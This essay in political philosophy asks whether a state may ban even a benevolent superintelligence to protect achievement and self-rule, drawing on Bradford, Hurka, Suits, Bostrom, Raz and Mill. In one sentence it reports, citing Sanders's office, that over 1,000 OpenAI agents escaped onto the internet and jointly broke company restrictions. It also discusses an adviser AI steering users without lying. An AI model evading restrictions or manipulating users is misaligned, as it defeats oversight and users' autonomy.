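# Whether a state may ban superintelligence to protect the good life

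## What a ban for the sake of the good life would be

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists, but several leading AI companies say they intend to build one, and since 2025 a growing number of scientists, clergy, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to forbid it. Most of them argue that people might lose control of the system and that it might kill them. Others worry that people who lived beside a superintelligence would stop striving, achieve little of their own and no longer govern themselves. They would count this as a loss even if the machine never hurt anybody.

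A *good-life ban* is a law that prohibits superintelligence because of this second worry. It raises a problem that a safety ban does not. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but people disagree deeply about whether a life of effort is better than a life of ease. Philosophers call a person's view of what makes a life worth living a *conception of the good*. A state that forbids superintelligence so that people keep striving seems to pick one such conception and enforce it on citizens who hold another. Political philosophers have long disputed whether a state may do that, and a ban on superintelligence would be a new and unusually large case.

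### "Not yet" and "never"

People who call for a ban on superintelligence may want it to last until superintelligence is safe, until the public consents, or forever. Only those who want one of the first two bans have agreed in advance to lift it under certain conditions.

The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, combines the first two demands. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released it on October 22, 2025, and it gathered almost 65,000 signatures. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments would keep in force until there is a broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public is firmly in favour.

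*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) uses almost the same words. The coalition behind it ranges from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Its ban would last until scientists broadly agree that "it can be done safely and controllably", again with strong public buy-in. The change from "will" to "can" may be an accident of drafting. Read literally, "can" lowers the bar a little, since scientists could agree that safe development is possible while doubting that the companies now attempting it would succeed.

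Signatories of the 2025 Statement disagree about what it calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, insists that it is "not a call for a temporary pause" but an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's reading fits the wording better, because the Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, however long they might take to meet.

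The reasons behind the two texts are more mixed than their conditions. A short note that accompanied the Statement, reproduced in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, lists concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; and national security and extinction. The last two are dangers in the ordinary sense. Dignity is closer to human flourishing. Obsolescence could count as either, because a person whose skills nobody needs loses an income and may also lose a sense of purpose.

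The two kinds of reason are easier to tell apart in the Declaration. Its signatories first name risks to stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democratic government. They then add, in a separate sentence, that the race to replace people threatens "the human experiences of childhood and family, faith, and community". Later they ask companies to design AI that will "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, calls work "an essential element of human dignity" in its own attached statement.

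These are good-life reasons, but the clause on superintelligence does not rely on them. The enfeeblement clause concerns how companies should design AI systems, and the conditions for lifting the ban do not refer to it. If scientists judged a superintelligence safe and the public welcomed it, the superintelligence clause would no longer prohibit it, even if the machine left people little to do. Voters might withhold their consent because they care about striving, but the signatories have not asked them to do so.

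Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence now, but not forever. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue for a halt because they expect superintelligence on the current path to kill everyone. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that humanity should build it "someday", after a massive improvement in understanding. They consider a civilisation locked forever into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian". In a companion piece, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and they reject "now or never" as a false choice. Yudkowsky and Soares could vote today for the same statute as a supporter of a good-life ban, but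 only they would vote to repeal it once researchers had solved the safety problem.

The most prominent advocates of a permanent ban are two American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced a bill for one on September 3, 2026. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists their reasons as loss of control, threats to security, freedom and life, and the power of "Big Tech oligarchs". Neither man mentions achievement or effort. The bill's supporters may not all want a ban that lasts forever. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*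 (2026), endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

The British campaign also appeals to danger. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The nonprofit ControlAI, which drafted the bill, campaigns against "extinction risk", as Pinsent Masons note in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI calls for a worldwide prohibition rather than a slowdown, arguing that such systems could overpower governments and wipe people out. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that nobody could control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods", which leaves open what he would think of one built by better methods. The British government will not back the bill, as Figueiredo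 (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

The protest group Stop AI gives the fullest argument for a permanent ban in its *Stop AI Proposal*. The group wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models and permanently ban new ones. It argues that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". It would staff the federal agency enforcing the ban only with people who believe that controlling such a system is impossible. According to Adam Coleman's summary in *Stop Building Super-Smart Machines Or We're All Dead*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly argues that people must not make such a machine because they cannot control it. Both arguments start from the premise that nobody should build such a system until it is safe, and add that nobody will ever be able to show it is safe.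 If someone refuted the second premise, the arguments would support a ban only until the system was shown to be safe.

Few of the calls for a permanent ban rest on the good life, and none of those above rests on it alone. The argument appears only in fragments. Stop AI's members believe that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and they fear that people who enjoyed their work will lose their purpose and no longer feel useful. But they would ban as much AI as it takes to keep humanity alive, which is a safety standard. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, wants machines to remain servants and people to remain "the architects of our own destiny", as he writes in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. But the 2025 Statement he signed is conditional. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has described a merger of people with AI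 as probably the best case. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that such a merger would end the human species. This is an objection to the outcome that optimists hope for, though it concerns the survival of humanity more than the value of effort.

### Supposing the danger away

When reasons are mixed together like this, we can separate them by supposing that the danger is gone and seeing which reasons remain. A *benevolent superintelligence* is one assumed, for argument's sake, to be safe, controllable and good for people's health and wealth. Nobody has to think this likely. Sanders's office cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which is hardly evidence that control is easy.

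Extinction and poverty are not reasons for this kind of ban, since the machine it would prohibit is benevolent and makes people richer. The fear of not feeling useful is still a reason. Benanti's worry is harder to classify. People who control a machine are still formally in charge, but they might find that it decides better than they do on every question, and then it is unclear what being in charge amounts to. Yudkowsky and Soares, who otherwise favor a ban, would oppose this one, because they would want a superintelligence that really was benevolent.

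The hypothetical also matters in practice. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That is a lower threshold than "far more capable than any human", and the summary lists no exception for a system that has been proved safe. The law would therefore ban a benevolent superintelligence even though its sponsors had given no reason against one. Anyone who wanted to keep the law after a system had been proved safe would need a new argument, and the obvious candidate is that the ban protects the good life.

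### Perfectionism and neutrality

*Perfectionism* is the view that some activities and ways of life are objectively better than others, whatever people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes two main versions. In the first, which goes back to Aristotle, a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as reason. In the second, philosophers list objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, without appealing to human nature. Either version could include achievement. Neither requires a single best life. A perfectionist can think that a scholar, an athlete and a devoted friend all live well, and that no common scale ranks their lives.

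A perfectionist need not object to superintelligence. Some perfectionists hold that great works of art and science have value apart from what they do for anyone's life. If so, a machine that proved deep theorems might make the world better, even if people had hoped to prove them first. A ban for the sake of the good life needs the narrower idea that the value lies in people making the art and doing the science themselves.

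*Political perfectionism* adds that the state may promote objectively better ways of life. Its main rival, *liberal neutrality*, holds that the state should not favour one conception of the good over another. Neutrality can mean two different things, and the difference is easiest to see in state funding of opera.

Suppose a government pays half the price of every opera ticket. If it does so because it considers opera finer than football, it violates *neutrality of justification*, which requires that the reasons for a law not depend on a contested conception of the good. If it does so because the opera house brings in enough tourists to pay for the subsidy, the justification is neutral, since football fans can accept that reason too. The subsidy still saves money only for opera lovers, so it fails *neutrality of effect*, which requires that a law leave every conception of the good equally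 easy to pursue.

Most of the philosophical debate concerns reasons and aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out formulations of neutrality based on consent, the state's aims and its justifications, none of which requires equal effects. Defenders often connect neutrality with *public reason*, the requirement that basic laws be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. Some supporters of neutrality think a neutral justification is not enough. For example, a state that promotes one religion because a shared faith keeps the peace has a neutral goal, but it hardly seems neutral. The same doubt would apply to a government that kept its citizens striving only to stop idle people from rioting.

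Neutrality of effect gives little help in deciding whether to ban superintelligence. A ban would prevent people from living as they want if they want a superintelligence to do their work and extend their health. If the pessimists are right, allowing it would make a life of real achievement much harder to lead. Somebody who insisted on equal effects would have to condemn both policies, but the state must adopt one of them, so the serious dispute is over how the state justifies its choice.

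### The argument in five premises

Nobody quoted above has written out the complete case for a good-life ban. It needs at least these steps:

1. Achievement and self-rule are objectively valuable.
2. Even a benevolent superintelligence would erode them.
3. That loss outweighs the benefits that a benevolent superintelligence would bring.
4. The state may act to protect a value that its citizens contest.
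5. A coercive ban is a permissible means of protecting this one, and a necessary one.

If all five are true, the state may forbid superintelligence even if it is safe. Here *achievement* means a worthwhile result that someone competently brings about through a difficult process, so winning the lottery does not count. *Self-rule* means that people direct their own lives and, together, their common affairs. It is close to *non-domination*, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with a person, even power that is never used.

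The first premise applies perfectionism to two particular goods, and it has to be perfectionist. Someone who thinks only pleasure or satisfied desire makes a life good can still regret the end of striving for the sake of people who enjoy it. But that gives them no reason to protect striving for people who would be glad to see it end, and the ban burdens those people most.

The second premise is partly a forecast and partly a claim about what achievement is. The benevolence assumption does not settle whether the premise is true, because it covers health and wealth but not whether people will still have anything difficult and worthwhile to do. Without this premise, a supporter of the ban has identified something precious but has not shown that superintelligence threatens it.

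The assumption that a superintelligence would be benevolent makes the third premise harder to defend. Critics of delay say that people would die waiting, because a superintelligence could cure cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would kill those patients along with everyone else. Someone who defends a ban for the sake of the good life cannot give that answer, because they have assumed that the machine is safe, and so they must accept that it would have saved those patients.

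Someone can consistently accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. A perfectionist about the good life has some reason to want the state to promote it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a presumption that other considerations can defeat, for instance if the attempt would undermine itself. The most influential recent critics of perfectionist politics are willing to grant, at least for argument's sake, that some lives are better than others, but they object to the state acting on that judgment.

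The fifth premise is much stronger than the fourth. A government that subsidises opera needs only the fourth, since nobody has to attend. An effective good-life ban would presumably need sanctions similar to those Sanders and Casar propose, which include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Coercion is also hard to reconcile with the goods in question, because people can realise many of them only by directing themselves, and the state cannot compel somebody to achieve something. A perfectionist can reply that the ban would only preserve the conditions under which effort still matters, leaving people to decide what to do with them. Even then, the fifth premise requires the ban to be necessary. If a milder policy, such as public money for research that people do without machines, preserved achievement and self-rule, the premise would be false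 and the case for prohibition would fail.

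## The argument that superintelligence would empty achievement of its value

Whether a benevolent superintelligence would make achievement less valuable depends on why achievement is valuable. If the value lies in difficulty, people could keep it by doing hard things themselves, even though a machine could do them. If the value lies in producing something that others need, people could not keep it, because the machine would meet those needs anyway.

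### Why difficulty might be good

People usually avoid difficulty when they can, so it seems strange that difficulty could make anything better. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) raises this puzzle in *Featured Philosop-her* about her own theory, which she develops in *Achievement* (2015). Her definition of achievement, like the one above, requires both difficulty, meaning effort, and competence, meaning roughly that people know what they are doing.

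An achievement can be valuable even if its result is not worth much. As the review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, standing on top of a high mountain has little value, but having climbed it can have a great deal. In *The Value of Achievements* (2012), Bradford argues that even the value of a product such as a cure for cancer cannot account for the whole value of achieving it.

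Bradford's explanation is perfectionist. Reason and will are two of the capacities that make people what they are, and a good life exercises both well. Acting competently takes reason, and effort takes will. An achievement uses the two together, and she thinks the combination is worth more than its parts. Someone who solved a chess problem at a glance and then held a heavy weight at arm's length would use both capacities, but would miss the extra value of using them in one activity.

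Thomas Hurka reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In *Perfectionism* (1993) he defends the version of perfectionism based on human nature, and in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006) he applies perfectionism to difficulty. He begins with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users the feeling of curing cancer or climbing Everest. Hurka thinks life on the machine lacks a rational connection to reality, because its users believe falsehoods and never accomplish anything.

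He then gives a deliberately artificial way to measure achievement. Each goal that a person reaches by more than luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal reached as a means to it. Someone who reaches seven unrelated goals gets seven units. If two small goals serve each of two intermediate goals, and both of those serve a final goal, the same number of goals is worth seventeen units: one for each small goal, three for each intermediate goal and seven for the final one. Longer and more varied plans score higher, and they are also harder because they can fail at more points. The content of the final goal doesn't affect the score, so winning a chess tournament could score as high as finding a cure for a disease.

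Bradford's and Hurka's theories both depend on claims about which human capacities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that any account of human nature can both give plausible results and explain why certain activities are good. Laziness also comes naturally to people, so Bradford and Hurka need a reason to exclude it from the capacities that matter.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects more specifically to Bradford's emphasis on effort, imagining a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with no effort of will. Bradford can reply that most writers would find such poems extremely hard to write, but in her theory the value comes from actually exercising the will, which this poet hardly does. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, concludes that the theory focuses too narrowly on the will and proposes that an achievement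 can express any of a range of human capacities.

*The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* offers a different solution, which matters more for superintelligence. On this account, a goal is difficult if other people would have to work hard to compete, even if the winner reached it easily. If people with access to a superintelligence count as competitors, almost nothing remains difficult, because they could match a scientist's discovery by asking for it. A defender could compare scientists only with people working unaided, just as we don't compare runners with cars. The problem does not arise in the same way on Bradford's view, because a machine's speed does not reduce the effort of a person who works without it.

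### A cure that takes twenty years or an hour

Suppose a researcher spends twenty years finding a cure for a fatal disease. Most of her experiments fail, but she solves hundreds of smaller problems on the way, and her cure saves lives. Suppose also that a superintelligence could have supplied the same cure in an hour.

If the machine provides the cure on the first day and she takes up sailing, she loses both the difficult work and the chance to save those patients. We can separate these two losses by changing the story. Suppose the patients get the machine's cure at once, and she still spends the twenty years finding it for herself without looking at the answer. Her work is as hard as before and takes as much reason and will, so by Bradford's standard she seems to have achieved about as much. But nobody needed her to do it, because the patients would all have lived without it.

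A person can also be needed without doing anything difficult. A donor with a very rare blood type may be the only person who can save a particular patient, yet giving blood takes less than an hour and very little skill.

Hurka argues that difficulty is good in itself, but that success at something worthwhile adds a further good. He borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life has gone better than if the city had been destroyed after his death. Hurka also considers a utopia in which people can cure diseases by pushing a button. They could still go through all the procedures of a present-day doctor, but they would miss the good of "producing intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist".

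The case against superintelligence is therefore stronger if it is about people being needed. A benevolent superintelligence could let everyone keep doing hard things, but it would prevent most people from being the reason that the sick recover.

This version also has an uncomfortable implication for the ban's supporters. The researcher was needed only because patients were dying and nobody else could help them, so a ban would preserve her role by withholding the machine's cure from them. Hurka mentions G. E. Moore's parallel observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Few people would conclude that we should keep some pain in the world so that others can feel compassion.

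Being needed is also a matter of degree. When two laboratories race to find the same cure and one wins by three months, the winners have brought the cure forward by only three months, even if they did superb work for decades. A superintelligence would shrink such margins to almost nothing in every field at once.

### The achievement gap

Machines already take over parts of people's work. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, ask how this affects the achievements of those who keep their jobs. Their opening example is Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 in 2016 to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. He retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. AlphaGo had not made Go any easier, and nobody had needed him to win even before it. His was a separate complaint,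 that he was no longer the best, and many contented amateurs would not share it.

For everyone else at work, Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by four variables:

- the value of the output
- how far the person caused it by more than luck
- what it cost them in effort, time, attention and stress
- whether they acted voluntarily

An *achievement gap* opens when automation weakens these, and they think it weakens the first three. Someone fully replaced by a machine loses the achievements of that job. Workers who maintain the machines still contribute, but they resemble a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible without playing in it. Workers who take orders from software, such as an Amazon warehouse worker following an algorithm's route, contribute little thought to the result. Supervisors keep more of the creative work, though even they may lose something. AlphaGo's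 programmers built a champion, but they did not work out the strategies that won its games.

An Uber driver might answer that technology has not made the job less demanding. Software finds the passengers and plans the route, but the driver may work longer hours and try harder to please customers for good ratings. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort does not restore the achievement if it goes into less valuable tasks or merely makes up for lower pay.

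*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a published reply, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but objects that the claim about achievement gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. A gap can open in one job while achievement grows overall, because workers relieved of routine tasks can move on to harder and more valuable ones. This is a good reply about ordinary automation, but it is much weaker against superintelligence, which would leave few harder tasks that need a person.

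Danaher and Nyholm also deny that people can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. If they are right, the twenty years spent by the researcher who refuses to look at the answer count for less than Bradford's theory suggests. Yet they count Sedol's victories at Go as achievements, even though Go's obstacles are invented and they think it neither good nor bad that he won. This is probably because the obstacles are the point of playing Go, while in medicine they only delay the cure. If so, the researcher could keep the value of her work only by treating it as a game.

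### A utopia of games

Bernard Suits defended that attitude in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue in which he sides with the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, try to get a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest way, carrying it there, and golfers accept the rules because they want to play golf.

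He then imagines a utopia that supplies everything people could otherwise get only by working. One of its inhabitants could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill. Suits concludes that people in such a world would mainly play games, and that game-playing is therefore the supreme good. By his definition, the researcher who ignores the machine's cure is also playing a game if she accepts that restriction for the sake of the search.

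Hurka rejects the claim that games are supreme but agrees that they have real value, for two reasons. Good games are difficult, and people who play them for their own sake also love difficulty for itself, which he considers a further good. He contrasts such players with a farmer who harvests by hand only because he cannot afford a machine. The farmer's work is also difficult, but he would gladly make it easier. In a utopia, everyone who harvested by hand would do so by choice.

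Hurka still ranks games below equally difficult work that does some good. He writes that we should admire Tiger Woods and Garry Kasparov, but less than we admire Nelson Mandela. Yet he also argues that the goods of utopia, including difficult games, could make it better on balance than any world where people must still work for results. This is awkward for advocates of a ban, because Hurka agrees with them that achievement has objective value and accepts that utopia would lack an important part of it.

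His co-author John Tasioulas disagrees, arguing in his half of *Games and the Good* that the main good internal to games is play, not achievement. If he is right, a world of games could be delightful but still a poor substitute for a world of achievements.

### Being needed after the work is gone

Suits assumed that people would at least have to practise their carpentry. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024) explains in his review that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, the loss of jobs, from *deep redundancy*, in which people do not need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains.

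The ability to put knowledge directly into a person's brain would not come quickly. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom explains that a machine would have to read, interpret and rewrite millions or even trillions of connections in the brain without damaging the person's character. Until a mature superintelligence could do that, people who wanted to understand something would still have to study it.

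Bostrom's first answer to deep redundancy is *artificial purpose*. People can adopt an arbitrary goal that includes a limit on how they may reach it, as golfers do. He grants that some people will find such purposes fake, so he also looks for real ones. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he imagines that one person wants another to do something personally. If the second person cares about the first, they have a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls this gimmicky and gives the example of someone who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest.

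More ordinary examples are easier to take seriously. A bride may be disappointed to learn that a machine wrote her friend's wedding speech, even if the speech was better for it. Robots cannot keep up a family's religious tradition on its behalf. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom also suggests that people may still want human priests and politicians, and that a robot parent could do every task better and still not replace the relationship. In all these cases it matters who does the thing, and a machine's greater skill doesn't change that.

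These purposes restore some of the value of being needed, but mostly in different activities from those that restore difficulty. A chess grandmaster does something very hard that hardly anyone needs, while a father is needed at his daughter's school play but only has to attend. Difficult work that strangers depend on, such as the researcher's, would become rare. Raising a child might be the most important activity that was still both difficult and needed, if parents did not hand the difficult parts to a machine.

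Bostrom doubts that life would lose its meaning if superintelligence emptied achievement of its value. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must actually produce value, which people in deep utopia could not do. According to Hammerton, Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but complains that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also does not say how to weigh a loss of meaning against great pleasure and beauty, a comparison that supporters of a ban need as much as he does.

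Even games might lose some of their value. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical in which scientists understand genes and training well enough to predict exactly how much each person will lift after two years in the gym. The contest would then depend on who missed the fewest sessions. Lifting would be as hard as ever, but there would be less suspense, and few people would train for years to confirm a number they already knew.

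### Work and dignity

Religious leaders and trade unionists often defend work without saying that it must be difficult. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note follows Pope Francis in describing work as part of the meaning of life and a path to personal growth, and it opposes technological progress that increasingly replaces human labour.

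Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour (Holy See Press Office, 2026). Leo XIV writes that technology is not "inherently evil", but that it is not neutral either, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. He asks politicians to promote "dignified work" and a fair distribution of the benefits of innovation (quoted in Newsday, 2026).

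The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also ties dignity to work, and it does not accept that AI adoption is inevitable. The eight policies it lists include stronger bargaining rights, better training and a voice for workers in AI research, but not a ban on machines that do people's jobs well.

A warehouse worker's job can have as much dignity in this sense as a scientist's. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that ties value to difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of perfectionism that give greater achievements extra weight, and an extreme version in which only a few great lives matter. If value lay mainly in very hard achievements, superintelligence would mostly threaten a talented minority. Far more people do work that somebody depends on, so the loss of being needed would be much more widespread. It might also damage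 their self-respect, though people who reject perfectionism would have reason to worry about that too.

But work cannot be the only source of dignity. Infants, retired people and people too ill to work also have dignity, as Catholic teaching emphasizes. If work expresses a dignity that people have anyway, a benevolent superintelligence would take away one important way of expressing it, but not the dignity itself.

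### Whether people stop trying or lose their skills

No experiment can settle whether a cure that nobody needs is still worth finding. But superintelligence could also lead people to achieve less, if they stopped trying once they no longer had to, or if they lost the necessary skills. Researchers have evidence on both possibilities.

Lotteries give people money at random, which makes them useful for studying motivation. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and a colleague compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' yearly earnings before tax quickly fell by a modest amount, about 1.1% of the prize, and stayed lower. Someone who won a million kronor, or roughly $140,000, earned about 11,000 kronor less each year.

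For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), the same three economists later surveyed more than 3,000 players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

These results count against the idea that people stop coping or stop working as soon as life gets easier. However, a million kronor is not enough for most young winners to retire on, so many still needed their wages. The prize made winners less dependent on work, but employers and customers still needed them, and a superintelligence would reduce that need. Life satisfaction also doesn't measure achievement, so a perfectionist could think that a winner who happily gave up painting had lost something.

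The fear of becoming mentally dependent on AI, which is common in surveys, has more to do with skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

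The researchers did not assign AI to doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. If the whole decline was a loss of skill, it is alarming for hospitals today, where a doctor may have to work without the system. It would not harm patients if a superintelligence were always there to examine them. But the doctors would still have become less competent, and competence is part of what Bradford means by achievement. They could stay competent by practising unaided, but they would no longer have a medical reason to do so.

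In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics without AI, some used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and some used a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers and did not give the answers. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. All of them then sat an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same.

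Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the study of endoscopists, though it covers only a few sessions with a model that is now old. It also suggests that the loss of skill isn't inevitable, since both chatbots ran on the same model and only one did harm. A superintelligence could presumably be an even better tutor. But students would have to choose the version that made them work, and after superintelligence they might have no exam to prepare for.

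## The argument that a benevolent superintelligence would end self-rule

People can rule themselves individually without doing so collectively, and vice versa. A citizen of a dictatorship may choose her career, friends and faith but have no say in the laws. A woman in a democracy may vote in every election while her family decides whom she marries and whether she works. Superintelligence could threaten either kind. If people asked it what to study and whether to divorce, but kept it out of politics, they might lose only individual self-rule. If it ran the economy and wrote the laws but gave no personal advice, people might lose only collective self-rule.

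Most arguments for self-rule are based on the risk that rulers will be cruel, selfish or badly informed. A benevolent superintelligence would be none of these, so its opponents need to explain what people lose when something wiser and kinder decides for them.

### What an autonomous life needs

Joseph Raz gives the best-known perfectionist account of individual self-rule, which he calls autonomy, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An autonomous person is part author of her own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the three things Raz thinks she needs: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* explains that mental abilities belong to the person, options to her circumstances, and independence to her relations with others.

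Raz illustrates the need for options with two imaginary lives. A man falls into a pit and can neither climb out nor call for help. He has enough food and eventually stops suffering, but he can decide only things like when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She is strong and ingenious, but she has no time to do or think about anything except escape. Neither leads an autonomous life, because the man has only trivial choices and any choice the woman makes could kill her.

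The man in Raz's example fell into the pit without anyone pushing him. Wall concludes in *Autonomy and Options* that bad luck can destroy autonomy just as another person's interference can. Independence is different, because people lose it only when someone coerces or manipulates them. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on this part of Raz's book, argues that his account depends on relations between people more deeply than readers may have appreciated.

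### An adviser that is always right

Suppose a superintelligence does nothing but give advice when asked, and its advice is always better than what the person asking would have decided alone.

Honest advice does not take away people's independence, because those who hear good reasons and act on them are still acting on their own judgment. But a superintelligence could probably predict how a person would react to every possible wording of its advice, and it has to choose one. Wall describes a man who reasons very well but whose surroundings another person controls, so that he reasons his way to whatever conclusions the controller wants. Intuitively, he isn't leading his life on his own terms. A superintelligence could do the same to its users without lying, so it would have to avoid both deceiving and steering them.

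Many people today live somewhat like the hounded woman, spending nearly all their time getting food or coping with illness, and a benevolent superintelligence would free them to think about something else. But it would also remove some options, such as finding a cure that patients still need. For Raz, the important question is whether the remaining choices would be as trivial as those of the man in the pit.

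Wall assumes that some good options have no definite ranking. He thinks people express their individuality by choosing among them, an idea he takes from Robert Nozick. If one career and one marriage were best for each person and a superintelligence could name them, choosing a career or a spouse would be trivial. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls decisions between unranked options "hard choices". Sigal Samuel gives an example in her December 2025 Vox essay, *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*. A woman wants to become a nun and also a mother. A superintelligence could describe both lives to her in perfect detail, but it could not tell her which was better, because neither life is better than the other.

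Having more options can also reduce autonomy. Wall's extreme example is the song of the sirens, which no sailor in the legend can resist. Milder temptations can lead people away from plans they care about, and perfect advice might be one of them. Someone who wants to work out for herself whether to forgive her brother may ask the superintelligence as soon as the thinking becomes painful. Wall concludes that the conditions for autonomy have a conservative side, which conflicts with eagerly welcoming new technology.

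Davradou and Wood similarly use Raz's condition about options to justify protecting the natural environment. A supporter of the ban could argue that governments should also protect a world in which human judgment is the best available. But they would have to count the options that superintelligence adds as well as those it removes, and the additions are likely to matter more than the losses for the hounded woman.

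Another problem is that a machine that stopped people from making mistakes would remove their bad options. Raz would see little loss in this, since he thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds that claim too strong. Wall also disagrees, arguing that for some people an adequate range of options must include some immoral ones.

That leaves mental abilities. An excellent adviser would not damage them immediately, but people who stopped making their own decisions might slowly lose the ability to make them.

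### Whether judgment withers without use

John Stuart Mill makes this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He claims that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. People who let the world choose their plan of life need no ability except imitation. Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thinks replacing the men and women of his time with these machines would be a considerable loss, however well the machines worked.

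Another of Mill's arguments for letting people run their own lives is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. A superintelligence might defeat this argument. Samuel reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that such a system could have a complete readout of a person's brain state. But Mill also says that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, whether or not it is best in itself, and a machine could know him better than he knows himself without refuting that.

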